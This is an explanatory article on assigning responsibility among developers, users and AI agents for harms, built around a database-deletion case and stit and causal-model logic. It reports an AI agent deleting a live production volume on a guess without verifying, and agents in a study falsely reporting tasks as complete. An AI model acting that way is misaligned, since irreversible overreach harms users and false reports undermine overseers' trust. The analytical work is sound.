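# Attributing responsibility for harms in multi-step AI agent actions under uncertainty

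## The question, the parties and a worked case

Attributing responsibility for an AI agent's actions means deciding who must answer for a harm the agent helped cause, and to what extent. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or an email account, without a person approving each step. Its developer trains and releases it, and its user gives it a task and access to files and accounts. Sometimes another business, the deployer, runs it for customers. Each party's conduct usually causes harm only in combination with the conduct of others and some bad luck, so each can blame someone else with some justification. Philosophers and logicians studied this problem in groups of people long before language models existed, and most of the tools for analyzing it come from their work.

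### The deletion case

In an invented example, a company asks an AI agent to repair a fault in its test system. The developer shipped the agent without a confirmation check on deletions. The user gave it credentials for every company system, although narrower ones would have been enough. Partway through the repair, the agent runs into an error, guesses that a storage volume belongs to the test system, and deletes it. The volume held the company's live customer records. The backup then fails, and the data are permanently lost.

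Five variables describe the case, each with the value 1 or 0.

| Variable | Value 1 | Value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| D (developer) | ships the agent without a check on deletions | ships it with a check |
| U (user) | grants broad credentials | grants narrow credentials |
| A (agent) | deletes the volume on a guess | stops to verify or ask |
| K (check) | a check, if present, would catch the deletion (probability 0.9) | a check would miss it (0.1) |
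| B (backup) | fails (probability 0.5) | works (0.5) |

K and B are independent. Harm occurs if U = 1, A = 1, B = 1, and either D = 1 (no check) or K = 0 (a check would have missed). That gives the following chances of harm.

| What the parties did | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| All three were careless (D = 1, U = 1, A = 1) | 0.5 |
| The developer added the check, the other two were careless (D = 0, U = 1, A = 1) | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
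| The user or the agent was careful (U = 0 or A = 0) | 0 |

Either the user or the agent could have removed the risk entirely, while the developer could only have cut it by nine-tenths. Beforehand, a party could have expected users to grant broad credentials half the time, and an agent with those credentials to delete something on a guess 2% of the time. In what actually happened, D, U, A and B all had the value 1, but K was never tested because no check existed.

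The case resembles an April 2026 incident that Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of a system kept for testing). The agent encountered a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This erased the live database and the backups on that volume in about nine seconds. No step in the process required confirmation. When the founder, Jer Crane, demanded an explanation, the agent wrote, "I didn't verify." The outcome was better than in the invented case because Railway kept separate disaster backups and restored the data, but only after an outage that Farrant (2026) put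 at more than 30 hours in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*.

What the two companies said about it afterwards is instructive. Crane blamed "systemic failures" in the way the industry connects agents to live systems. Railway's chief executive, as Leib reported, spoke of a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions, and added that the agent had called an old interface that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. They hardly disagreed about the sequence of events. Crane was pointing at missing safeguards, and the host at the agent and, by way of the token, at the customer who had supplied it. (The missing safeguard was partly the host's own. The deletion case folds it into the developer's choice, to keep the arithmetic small.)

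### Causing harm, deserving blame, owing compensation

Some of that quarrel arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome or failed to prevent it, regardless of knowledge or intent. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of blame or praise for the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference with someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion. If that person had no reason to expect an explosion, their moral responsibility is in doubt even though they clearly contributed to causing it.

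Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and it can exist without moral fault. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, give the example of the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous car. The safety operator in the car was the main person to blame, yet Uber, which owned the car, took on the duty to remedy the consequences. Strict liability imposes such a duty whether or not anyone was at fault. How these rules apply to AI agents remains unsettled. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

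A court usually has to pick a cause from a chain of events before it can assign liability, and ordinary judgement is an unreliable guide. Carro (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge chains of events in which an AI system contributed to a harm. Where a human set the goal and the AI chose the means, as in the deletion case, participants assigned more causal responsibility to the AI. When Carro reversed the roles, they judged the human to be more of a cause, even where the human and the AI performed the same action. They also rated the developer as highly causal despite its distance from the harm, which lowered the user's rating but left the AI's unchanged. These judgements seem to depend on what kind of party acted as well as on what it did, which is a reason to use explicit definitions.

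All of this concerns responsibility for an outcome that has already happened, but people also use the word for duties about the future. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates the difference with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. One can ask what responsibility the marksmen and their commanders bear for the death, but before anyone fired they were also responsible for protecting bystanders, relatives and the police themselves. The paper draws on the legal scholar Peter Cane, who holds that the law attributes responsibility for the past partly to prevent bad behavior in the future.

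A party can have a duty to prevent harm even when there is no harm to answer for. In the deletion case, the developer arguably has a duty to build in a check even before any user has lost data. If the backup had worked, as it would half the time, all three parties would have been just as careless, but there would have been no lost data to answer for.

### The conditions of moral responsibility

Philosophers commonly require three things before they hold a party morally responsible for an outcome: control over the action, a causal link from the action to the outcome, and some awareness of the possible consequences. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) turns these conditions into a schema meant to fit machines as well as people. The awareness condition excuses a train driver whose train hits a car that was crossing the line illegally, or a hotel guest who turns on a light and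 sets off a short circuit. Beckers's version of this condition requires the party to believe that another action would have let it avoid being responsible.

Researchers disagree about how demanding the conditions are. For current AI systems, Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of the program as under the system's control, so the deleting agent would easily meet the control condition. Lima and Cha use a longer list that adds moral agency and wrongdoing, and conclude that an AI system meets only the causal condition. Researchers also disagree about how a party must be linked to the outcome. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* compares seven simple criteria, one of which requires that a party contributed causally to the outcome, while another requires that it promoted the outcome.

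The developer's best defence in the deletion case is lack of awareness. It had probably never heard of this company or this volume, but it could easily have foreseen that some agent with broad credentials would one day delete something valuable. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, some require a belief that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might result, while others accept a more general belief that someone might come to harm. Philosophers also often ask only whether the consequence was reasonably foreseeable, and by that standard, never having thought about deletions would not excuse the developer.

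### Chance and ignorance

The probabilities in the deletion case could reflect either ignorance or chance. If the backup disk had died a month earlier and nobody had looked, the figure of 0.5 would reflect only people's ignorance, and one test restore would have replaced it with certainty. If the disk had instead been sound until the restore and then broken at random, nobody could have known beforehand, however diligent they were. The probability is the same in both scenarios, but only in the first can we blame somebody for not finding out. The deletion case treats K and B as matters of chance.

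What the parties did not know about one another is ignorance. It makes the same loss look very different from different positions:

- A developer about to ship the agent without a check faces a risk of 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one task in 200. With the check, the risk is one in 2,000.
- A user about to grant broad credentials to an agent without a check faces 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one in 100.
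- At the moment of deletion the risk is one in two, for anyone who knows what the volume holds. The agent had guessed that it held test data, so by its own estimate the risk may have been close to nothing.

Beckers formally separates whether an action caused the harm from whether the party should have acted differently. The first depends on the causal setting, which consists of the equations that say how each thing depends on others and the actual values of all background factors, known or not. The second depends on the party's epistemic state, which is the probability distribution over such settings that the party held before acting. Even this treatment does not cover some risks because, as van de Poel and Sand point out, people may be unable to learn of them until they have materialised.

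After the event, everyone knows that the backup failed, but nobody will ever know whether a check would have caught this particular deletion. The most anyone can say is that a check would have saved the data with probability 0.9. It is also hard to write a rule that handles risk sensibly. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) tests several measures of responsibility for outcomes that depend on chance. One of them assigns full responsibility for the past in every situation of a test example, because nobody in it can avoid taking some risk. The developer is in a similar position. Even with the check in place, a risk of 0.05 remains once the other two have been careless, so a rule that condemned everyone who left any risk would treat the careful developer and the careless one alike.

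### Why many steps make it harder

In the deletion case, each party makes one decision. A real agent may take hundreds of steps. Its trajectory is the sequence of states, observations and actions that occurred, and it raises problems that a single decision does not.

The guess did damage only because the user had granted the agent broad credentials before it started. An agent's own earlier actions can also affect what it does later. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, storage and a command line, and let them edit their own memory files and operating instructions. A careless note that such an agent writes to its memory on Monday can contribute to a deletion on Thursday, and it is unclear which of the two steps an investigation should focus on.

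Later parties can also intervene, or fail to. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of a law-abiding driver who braked for a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. The result of the braking depended on the lorry driver. At PocketOS, the host's disaster backups turned a permanent loss into a long outage, although the agent's actions were the same.

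The number of candidate causes grows quickly as well. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies settings in which several parties act over time, each seeing only part of the situation. In a simulated game with 12 actions in total, most trajectories had at least 13 actual causes of the outcome. There can be more causes than actions because several actions together can count as one cause. The choice of definition also matters. When what the paper treats as faults in the definitions were corrected, the maximum total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

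The records are also often poor. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing the agents that Shapira and colleagues had set up, and in several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent was involved at all. In *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, Prada (2026) describes a Swedish television series that had to be completely re-edited after its footage disappeared. A rumour spread that AI had deleted the footage, but the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup.

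### Three families of account

Formal work on these problems falls into three families, and each answers a different question about the deletion case.

Stit logics (from "seeing to it that") identify what a party's choice guaranteed, regardless of chance and what the other parties did. Theories of actual causation identify which events in the actual trajectory brought about a particular loss. Degree measures quantify how much each party's conduct mattered. The best known is by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) describes the measure's aim as determining how pivotal a party's actions were for the outcome, which depends partly on how many actions were jointly needed to cause that outcome.

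## What an agent's choice guarantees: stit logics

Stit logics describe an action by what it makes certain. "The agent ran a delete command" becomes "the agent saw to it that the volume was gone", which leaves out the command. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) therefore classes stit with the theories that identify an action with its result and ignore the means. The philosophers Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff, Ming Xu and John Horty developed much of stit as an account of agency in a world whose future is open. Computer scientists later adopted it for systems in which several agents act at once.

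### Moments, histories and choices

Stit theorists picture time as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree with one past and, usually, several possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one full course of events. Many histories can pass through the same moment, so a sentence about the future is true or false only relative to both a moment and a history. Just after the deletion, "the data will be permanently lost" is true on the histories in which the backup fails and false on the others.

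An agent's choice rules out some histories but can't select a single one, because other agents and chance also affect what happens. The theory represents the agent's options as a partition of the histories through the moment, which sorts them into groups called cells, with each history in exactly one cell. Each cell is an option, and choosing it confines the future to the histories in that cell. In the deletion case, the agent had two options when it came to the storage volume, deleting and stopping to verify. The cell for deleting contains some histories in which the backup works and some in which it fails. The data survive in every history in the cell for stopping to verify.

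An agent cannot choose now between histories that divide only later, so histories that stay together past the present moment must lie in the same cell. Choices that different agents make at the same moment must also be independent, meaning that every combination of their options is possible. *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot, 2021) quotes Horty's version of this condition, that "each agent must be able to perform any of his available actions" whatever the others do at that moment. It also quotes Belnap and Perloff, who let one agent's choice affect another's options only if that choice lies in the causal past.

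The deletion case seems to conflict with independence, because narrow credentials would take away the agent's option of deleting the volume. Placing the user's choice at an earlier moment solves the problem. So does reading "deletes" as "issues the delete command", because an agent with narrow credentials could still issue the command, though the system would refuse to carry it out.

An agent α sees to it that φ, written [α]φ, if the statement φ holds on every history in the cell that α chose. Under this definition, every agent sees to it that φ whenever φ is inevitable. The deliberative version, which Horty and Belnap studied in 1995, therefore also requires that φ was not already settled. In symbols, it is [α]φ ∧ ¬□φ, where □φ means that φ holds on every history through the moment. Similarly, ◇φ means that φ holds on at least one of those histories.

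An agent can guarantee a result without being needed for it. In one of Sergot's examples, either of two people can detonate a bomb by pressing a button, and both press. Each of them deliberatively sees to it that the bomb goes off, although the other's press alone would have set it off. If both buttons must be pressed, neither person alone sees to it that the bomb goes off, but the pair does, because a group's cell is the overlap of its members' cells.

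### Active and passive responsibility

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) uses these parts to define six kinds of responsibility. It starts from three categories that the logician Jan Broersen derived from the law's distinctions between guilty states of mind. An agent is causally responsible for what it brought about, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it did so knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form, for contributing to an outcome, and a passive form, for failing to prevent one.

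In the formulas, K means "α knew that" and I means "α intended that". Knowing a statement requires it to be true in every situation that α could not tell apart from the actual one.

| Responsibility for φ | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, active | [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | α saw to it that φ, and could have seen to it that not φ |
| Causal, passive | φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | φ happened, and α could have seen to it that it did not |
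| Informational, active | K[α]φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ | α knowingly saw to it that φ, and could knowingly have prevented φ |
| Informational, passive | φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ | φ happened, α knew it was not making sure of preventing φ, and α could knowingly have prevented it |
| Motivational, active | K[α]φ ∧ I[α]φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ | α knowingly and intentionally saw to it that φ, and could knowingly have prevented φ |
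| Motivational, passive | φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ I¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ | φ happened, α knowingly and intentionally refrained from preventing it, and α could knowingly have prevented it |

Nobody in the deletion case is actively responsible for the loss, either individually or as a group, because the choices of all three parties together, including the agent's choice to delete, still left a chance that the backup would work. *Time, Chance, and Action* (Haddawy, 2013) attaches changing probabilities to branching histories, and one can follow the chance of a permanent loss along the tree in the same way. That chance rose with each party's choice, but nobody chose the backup failure that finally raised it to 1.

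The user and the agent are both passively responsible in the causal sense, because the loss happened and each could have ruled it out, the user by granting narrow credentials and the agent by stopping.

The developer's responsibility depends on what options it had. If it could only ship the agent with or without the check, it is not even passively responsible, because the check might have missed this deletion and so couldn't guarantee safety. If it could also have kept the agent off the market, it is passively responsible, because that option would have guaranteed safety. In practice a developer almost always has that option, which makes it passively responsible for every loss its agents cause, however good its checks are. The formula then no longer distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one.

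All six formulas require that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome, a stronger condition than the deliberative version has. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that this makes the definitions lenient on blameworthy agents. Suppose two gunmen can each fire a shot that is certain to kill, and only one fires. He saw to it that the victim died, but he could not have guaranteed the victim's survival, because the other man might have fired. He is therefore not causally responsible under any of the six formulas.

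### Ignorance as an excuse

The agent had guessed that the volume held test data. It could not rule out situations in which the guess was right and deleting the volume posed no danger to the customer records, so it did not know that it was failing to protect them. This clears it of passive informational responsibility, even though it could have avoided the problem by asking. The same reasoning does not clear a user who knows that the credentials reach live systems. That user also knows that granting them does not guarantee the records' safety, and narrower credentials would have been enough for the task.

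Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, instead define an agent or group as blameworthy for φ if φ is true and the agent or group knew how to prevent it. Knowing how is a strong condition because it requires a single course of action that prevents φ in every starting situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the real one.

They illustrate it with a truck whose brakes have failed as it approaches an intersection. The driver of a car sees that the truck is not slowing down and knows that either speeding up or slowing down will avoid a collision, but cannot tell which of the two will work without knowing the truck's exact speed. The driver slows down, and they collide. The driver is not blameworthy, because the driver knew there was a way to prevent the collision but not which it was. A self-driving car that had received the truck's speed by radio and still slowed down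 would be blameworthy.

Unlike the driver, the deleting agent knew how to prevent the loss, if it can be said to know anything, because stopping to ask would have protected the records whether its guess was right or wrong. That knowledge would make it blameworthy, since Naumov and Tao do not require it to know that a loss would follow. The user is also blameworthy, but the developer is again not, unless it could have withheld the agent.

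The two accounts disagree about whether failing to recognise a danger excuses someone who had an obviously safe alternative. For AI agents, Naumov and Tao's answer, that it does not, seems better. An agent that never doubts its guesses would always meet the other account's condition for an excuse, and an agent has most reason to ask a person when it does not know what it is about to delete.

Naumov and Tao's definition is less useful for narrowing down a group, because if the user is blameworthy, so is any group that includes the user, such as the user together with the developer. They defend this by pointing to ordinary English, in which a headline can blame millennials for declining sales of American cheese even if some millennials like it.

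### Obligations and levels of blame

Failing to prevent something is a fault only if one ought to have prevented it. Horty's approach gives each history a value and compares an agent's options by dominance. One option dominates another if its outcomes are never worse, whatever the other agents do, and are better in at least one case. An agent ought to see to whatever all its undominated options guarantee.

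This leads to odd results when the agent does not know what situation it is in. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss Horty's puzzles about a hidden coin. In one, a correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and declining to bet wins €5. Whichever way the coin lies, the best option is to bet on that side, so the agent ought to gamble and even knows that it ought to. That is poor advice for an agent that cannot see the coin. They therefore separate an objective obligation, which depends on the actual situation, from a subjective one, which compares options across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Under the subjective comparison, none of the three options dominates another, so the agent has no subjective obligation to gamble. If declining wins €10 instead of €5, the agent subjectively ought to decline.

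Ramírez Abarca's four levels of blame combine objective and subjective obligation. Blame is greatest at level 1, where the agent failed to do what it was both objectively and subjectively obliged to do. Level 2, where the agent violated only a subjective obligation, carries more blame than level 3, where it violated only an objective obligation that it could not have known applied. At level 4 the agent had neither obligation, and normally there is nothing to blame it for.

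To find the deleting agent's level, suppose that stopping to check takes an hour, restoring a working backup also takes an hour, and a permanent loss is as bad as losing 1,000 hours. With live data on the volume, stopping dominates deleting, so the agent had an objective obligation to protect the data. But if the volume had held test data, deleting it at once would have saved an hour. Neither option dominates across both situations, so the agent had no subjective obligation and is at level 3. If checking had taken no time, stopping would have dominated in the subjective sense too, and the agent would have been at level 1.

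That is hard to accept, because the comparison does not depend on whether the check takes an hour or a second, or on how likely the agent thinks it is that the data are live. Even a tiny saving of time, in just one situation the agent cannot exclude, cancels the subjective obligation.

### When nothing is guaranteed

Defining responsibility by guarantees has a more general difficulty, which is that any remaining chance of a good outcome, however small, removes active responsibility. The verdict that nobody was actively responsible for the loss did not depend on the 0.5 figure. If the backup had worked only one time in a million, the agent's choice would still not have guaranteed the loss. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, calls it "highly unrealistic" to assume that action never fails.

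Passive responsibility does not require the harm to have been certain, but it does require an alternative that would certainly have been safe. The developer with an imperfect check therefore escapes passive responsibility, and would still escape it if the check caught all but one deletion in a million.

Sergot shows that the requirement is too strict, using an example in which Alice and Bob can each carry a vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Alice takes it out, Bob does nothing, and it rains. Under the requirement, Alice is not passively responsible, because Bob might have carried the vase out if she hadn't, so she could not have guaranteed that it would stay dry. Sergot instead holds everyone else's actual choices fixed and asks whether Alice could then have ensured a different outcome. She could, so she is responsible. The same change would matter for a company running two agents with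 the same credentials. One agent could not guarantee the volume's survival by leaving it alone, but doing so would have been enough given that the other agent left it alone.

The repair does not help with the developer. Even with the user's and the agent's choices held fixed, there would still have been a 0.05 chance of losing the data if the developer had added the check. In Belnap and Perloff's terms, the developer would be a mere bystander, because it does not belong to any minimal group that could have prevented the loss.

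Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* gives a sharper example of the same failure. Alice and Bob must each shoot at an innocent person and can secretly load either a blank or a bullet. One bullet may or may not kill, but two certainly will. Both choose bullets, the person dies, and both surely bear some responsibility. Yet neither choice alone guaranteed the death, and neither agent could have guaranteed survival by choosing a blank, even with the other's choice held fixed.

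Streit argues that the intuitions behind all these examples depend on probability. On this view, a party is responsible if the outcome occurred and the party had an option that would have made it less likely. The comparison can either hold the other parties' choices fixed or treat them as uncertain. The usual definitions of active and passive responsibility are special cases of this principle, in which one of the two probabilities being compared is 0 or 1. Streit sees no point in looking for a definition that handles every case without probabilities.

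This principle does reach the developer. With the other choices held fixed, the check would have reduced the chance of loss from 0.5 to 0.05. From the developer's position before release, it would have reduced it from 0.005 to 0.0005. But a yes-or-no test based on any reduction at all casts the net very wide. A developer that shipped a check catching 90% of deletions would also be responsible if it could have shipped one catching 91%. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead use the size of the difference to define a degree of blameworthiness.)

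### Attempts and forbidden risks

Broersen had earlier added probabilities to stit in a different way. Each agent has beliefs about what the others, including nature, will do, and these determine how likely the agent thinks each option is to produce φ. The logic can then express that an agent made a choice with at least a given chance of success. Broersen defines an attempt as a choice that gives φ the highest chance of any available option, provided that some other option gives it a lower chance. The chance need not be high, so buying a lottery ticket counts as an attempt to win the jackpot.

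This lets the logic credit a developer that includes the check with attempting to protect the data, even though the developer cannot guarantee that the data will survive. But the definition gives badly wrong results for harms. In the deletion case as set out, each of the three parties had two options and took the one with the higher chance of loss, so by Broersen's definition all three were attempting to lose the data.

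Broersen (2014), in *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, avoids this result for a drunk driver by adding another option to the model. The man has drunk ten beers and drives home carefully, believing that he has a 0.1 chance of hitting somebody and a 0.4 chance of being stopped by the police. The added option makes these outcomes as likely as possible. Because he did not take it, he counts as negligent rather than as attempting to hit anyone. Adding an option to destroy the backup as well could clear the deleting agent in the same way. But it seems wrong that whether a party was attempting harm should depend on whether the modeller included a worse option that the party never considered. Intention has to be represented by something other than the available options, as it is in Ramírez Abarca's formulas.

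Broersen uses the driver in an argument about luck. In one version, the police stop him and fine him €300. In the other, he kills a pedestrian and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter. Broersen concludes that the driver was equally wrong morally in both cases because he took the same risk, and that only the law has reason to treat them differently. On this account, an agent violates a moral prohibition by making a choice with a believed risk of harm of at least some threshold k, whether or not the harm occurs.

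Thresholds handle the developer's case better than any approach so far, because they can separate the careful developer from the careless one. If the threshold k is 0.001, shipping without a check (a risk of 0.005) is a violation and shipping with one (0.0005) is not. If k is 0.02, neither is a violation, and nor is the user's choice, which carried a risk of 0.01. Broersen leaves open where the threshold should lie, but suggests looking at the risks an ordinary person would take. The deleting agent is harder to judge because the verdict depends on the risk it believed it was taking, and an agent that confidently mistakes live data for test data may stay below any threshold.

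Broersen's formula for legal prohibitions contains a slip that brings back the original problem. In the first version, there is a violation if an agent takes a risk of at least k and the harm occurs. Broersen then simplifies this to a rule that applies only to choices that make the harm certain, and presents the two as equivalent. The first implies the second, but not the reverse. If a choice with a 0.5 chance of harm goes unpunished when the harm occurs, this breaks the first rule but satisfies the second. The simplified rule would not cover the drunk driver or the deleted records, so only the first version should be used.

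### Expected utility

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, instead revise how obligations are defined, replacing dominance with expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one to be. Relative to its own beliefs, an agent ought to see to any result that every option with the highest expected utility guarantees.

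In an example from the film *The Verdict*, a patient who needs surgery has eaten an hour before, which makes the anaesthetic deadly, but the chart wrongly indicates an empty stomach. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. In the model, the anaesthetist believes an empty stomach is nine times as likely as a full one. A successful anaesthetic has value 1, refusing has value 0, and a death has value −1. Giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the anaesthetist did what seemed obligatory, which is a good reason to excuse them for causing the death.

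The excuse depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a death scored −10, the same beliefs would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the anaesthetist ought to have refused. This sensitivity is an advantage over dominance, under which the size of a loss makes no difference. With the hourly figures used above, the deleting agent ought to have stopped if it put the chance that the volume held live data above about 1 in 500. A check that took a second would make that threshold much lower.

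The calculation still has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't account for whether a belief was justified, which has to be settled separately. If the anaesthetist, who relied on a chart, and the deleting agent, which only guessed, were equally confident, the calculation would excuse both. Second, it doesn't connect the developer's fault in omitting the check to the loss of the data. Probabilities help determine which option is best, but an obligation still covers only what the best options guarantee. If shipping with the check was the developer's best option, the developer ought to have seen to it that the agent had a check. It does not follow that the developer ought to have seen to it that the data survived, because even its best option could not ensure that.

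### Strategies over many steps

The earlier example of the careless memory note shows how the definitions apply over several steps. Suppose the agent can wrongly note on Monday that the volume holds test data, and on Thursday it decides whether to delete the volume. Leaving out the note on Monday would not guarantee safety, since the agent might still delete the volume on Thursday. If each choice is considered separately, the agent is passively responsible only for Thursday's choice.

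Horty also developed a version of stit for strategies. A strategy specifies a choice for each moment the agent may reach, and it guarantees φ if φ holds on every history consistent with it. On Monday the agent did have a strategy that guaranteed safety, which was to leave out the note and then stop and ask on Thursday. Under this version, the agent is passively responsible from Monday on.

The result is more complete but less informative. At almost every step before the deletion, an agent had a strategy that would have avoided it, so the test marks almost every step. An agent that can edit its own instructions may also be unable to commit on Monday to what it will do on Thursday, which makes it doubtful that the strategy was available.

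One alternative is to treat the whole task as a single choice. Broersen does this with the drive home and regards the freedom to do so as an advantage of stit. Sergot's example of a screaming onlooker shows how this can go wrong. A person on top of a building may jump, and if they do, the onlooker may scream. If the jump and the scream are modelled as one moment, the person jumps and dies in every history in which the onlooker screams, so by screaming, the onlooker sees to it that the person dies. An alarm that sounds only after a deletion would likewise see to it that the volume was deleted. Separating the events into two moments avoids this absurd result, because the death is already settled when the onlooker screams.

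In Sergot's one-moment model, the screamer and the jumper do not choose independently, and the model does not show which of them was reacting to the other. It would be the same if the scream made the person jump. Sergot concludes that stit does not represent causal dependence between actions, so its verdicts are reliable only where the choices at a moment are causally independent. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which mostly act by reacting to what users and other programs have just done.

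### Whether a trained agent has a choice

All of these verdicts treat deleting and stopping as the agent's options. In another passage that Sergot quotes, Xu asks that an option's realization be "exclusively up to the agent". This does not obviously hold for an agent whose developer trained it to respond in particular ways.

Training does not violate independence, because it happens in the agent's past. In *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, Broersen and Meyer (2014) take independence to express freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will and freedom of action. An agent could be free in that limited sense even if someone else had formed all its dispositions.

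In stit logic, the developer cannot have used training to see to it that the agent deliberatively saw to the deletion. Sergot notes that, given independence, no agent can do this to another at a single moment. The same holds when the choices are made at different times. If the agent had a real alternative when it reached the volume, then some history through that moment contains no deletion. That history had not yet separated from the actual one when the developer trained the agent, so it belongs to the cell that the developer chose, and the developer's choice did not guarantee the deletion. If no such history existed, the deletion was already settled, the agent had no choice to make, and responsibility goes back to whoever last had an alternative.

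Language models usually select their output at random from probabilities shaped by training, so both histories will usually be open. But the failed backup also had two open histories, and nobody would call its failure a choice. The modeller decides whether a division among histories is a choice or chance before applying the logic. Broersen mentions a compatibilist view on which a choice could be determined in advance and the agent could still regard every option as available to it, because it cannot know that its choice is determined. That view would more easily count a trained agent as making choices, provided that the agent has beliefs about its own options at all.

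Broersen also remarks that a father bears some remote moral responsibility for his children's wrongdoing because he brought them up. A developer's responsibility for what it trained may be of this kind, but it is hard to express as a guarantee. If training had left the agent even a one-in-a-million chance of stopping before the deletion, the developer would not have seen to the deletion. Under the deliberative definition, only the agent would have seen to it.

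## Which steps actually caused the harm

An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "This deletion destroyed these records" is a claim about an actual cause, while "careless agents lose data" describes a general tendency. Most formal work on actual causes uses structural causal models, which consist of equations for what depends on what. Because of these equations, the models can show that one party acted because of what another had done, unlike stit logic.

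### Equations and interventions

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) introduces structural equations with the example of a forest fire. Three variables record whether the forest burns (F), whether lightning strikes (L) and whether an arsonist drops a match (M). If either lightning or a match can start a fire alone, then F = L ∨ M, where ∨ means "or". If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, then F = L ∧ M, where ∧ means "and". The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Lightning and matches determine whether there is a fire, but a fire that starts in some other way does not make lightning strike.

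An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the model. To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for M with M = 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and solves them again. If lightning struck and either source alone was enough to start the fire, the forest still burns.

The modeller also decides which variables to take as given, called the background, and only the remaining variables can be causes. Modellers usually put chance in the background. For example, lightning doesn't always start a fire. Instead of attaching a probability to the equation, a modeller can add a background variable for everything else that matters, such as how dry the wood is, so that the background fully determines the outcome.

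The equation for the deletion case is H = U ∧ A ∧ B ∧ (D ∨ ¬K), where ¬ means "not" and H = 1 means that the data are lost. In this equation, K has a definite value on the day of the deletion, even though nobody can find out what it was.

### But-for causes

Under the law's standard "but-for" test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In a structural causal model, one applies this test by changing that event alone and seeing whether the outcome changes. Setting U, A or B to 0 in the deletion case makes H = 0, so the broad credentials, the agent's deletion and the backup's failure are each but-for causes. Setting D to 0 leaves H = ¬K, so the missing check is a but-for cause if a check would have caught this deletion (K = 1), but not if it would have missed it (K = 0).

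The test fails when several things are each enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. In an example Beckers discusses, two assassins shoot at the same moment and both bullets pierce the victim's heart. Neither shot is a but-for cause, because the other would still have killed the victim. When K = 0, the developer can offer the same excuse as each assassin, because the deletion would have gone through with or without a check.

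### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a weaker requirement in 1985. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that all held and were together enough to produce the outcome. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) expresses the test in structural equations. A set is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the model's other variables take, with the background unchanged. Each assassin's shot passes the test, even though the other shot was also sufficient, because the shot alone is sufficient for the death and an empty set is not.

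Preemption is harder to handle. It occurs when one process produces an outcome and cuts off another that would otherwise have produced it. In early preemption, the backup process never starts. Beckers gives the example of a trainee assassin who shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. In late preemption, the backup process starts but doesn't finish. Suppose instead that both assassins shoot, but one is slightly faster, so the victim collapses and the slower assassin's bullet misses. The faster shot obviously caused the death, but it was not a but-for cause, because the slower shot would otherwise have killed the victim.

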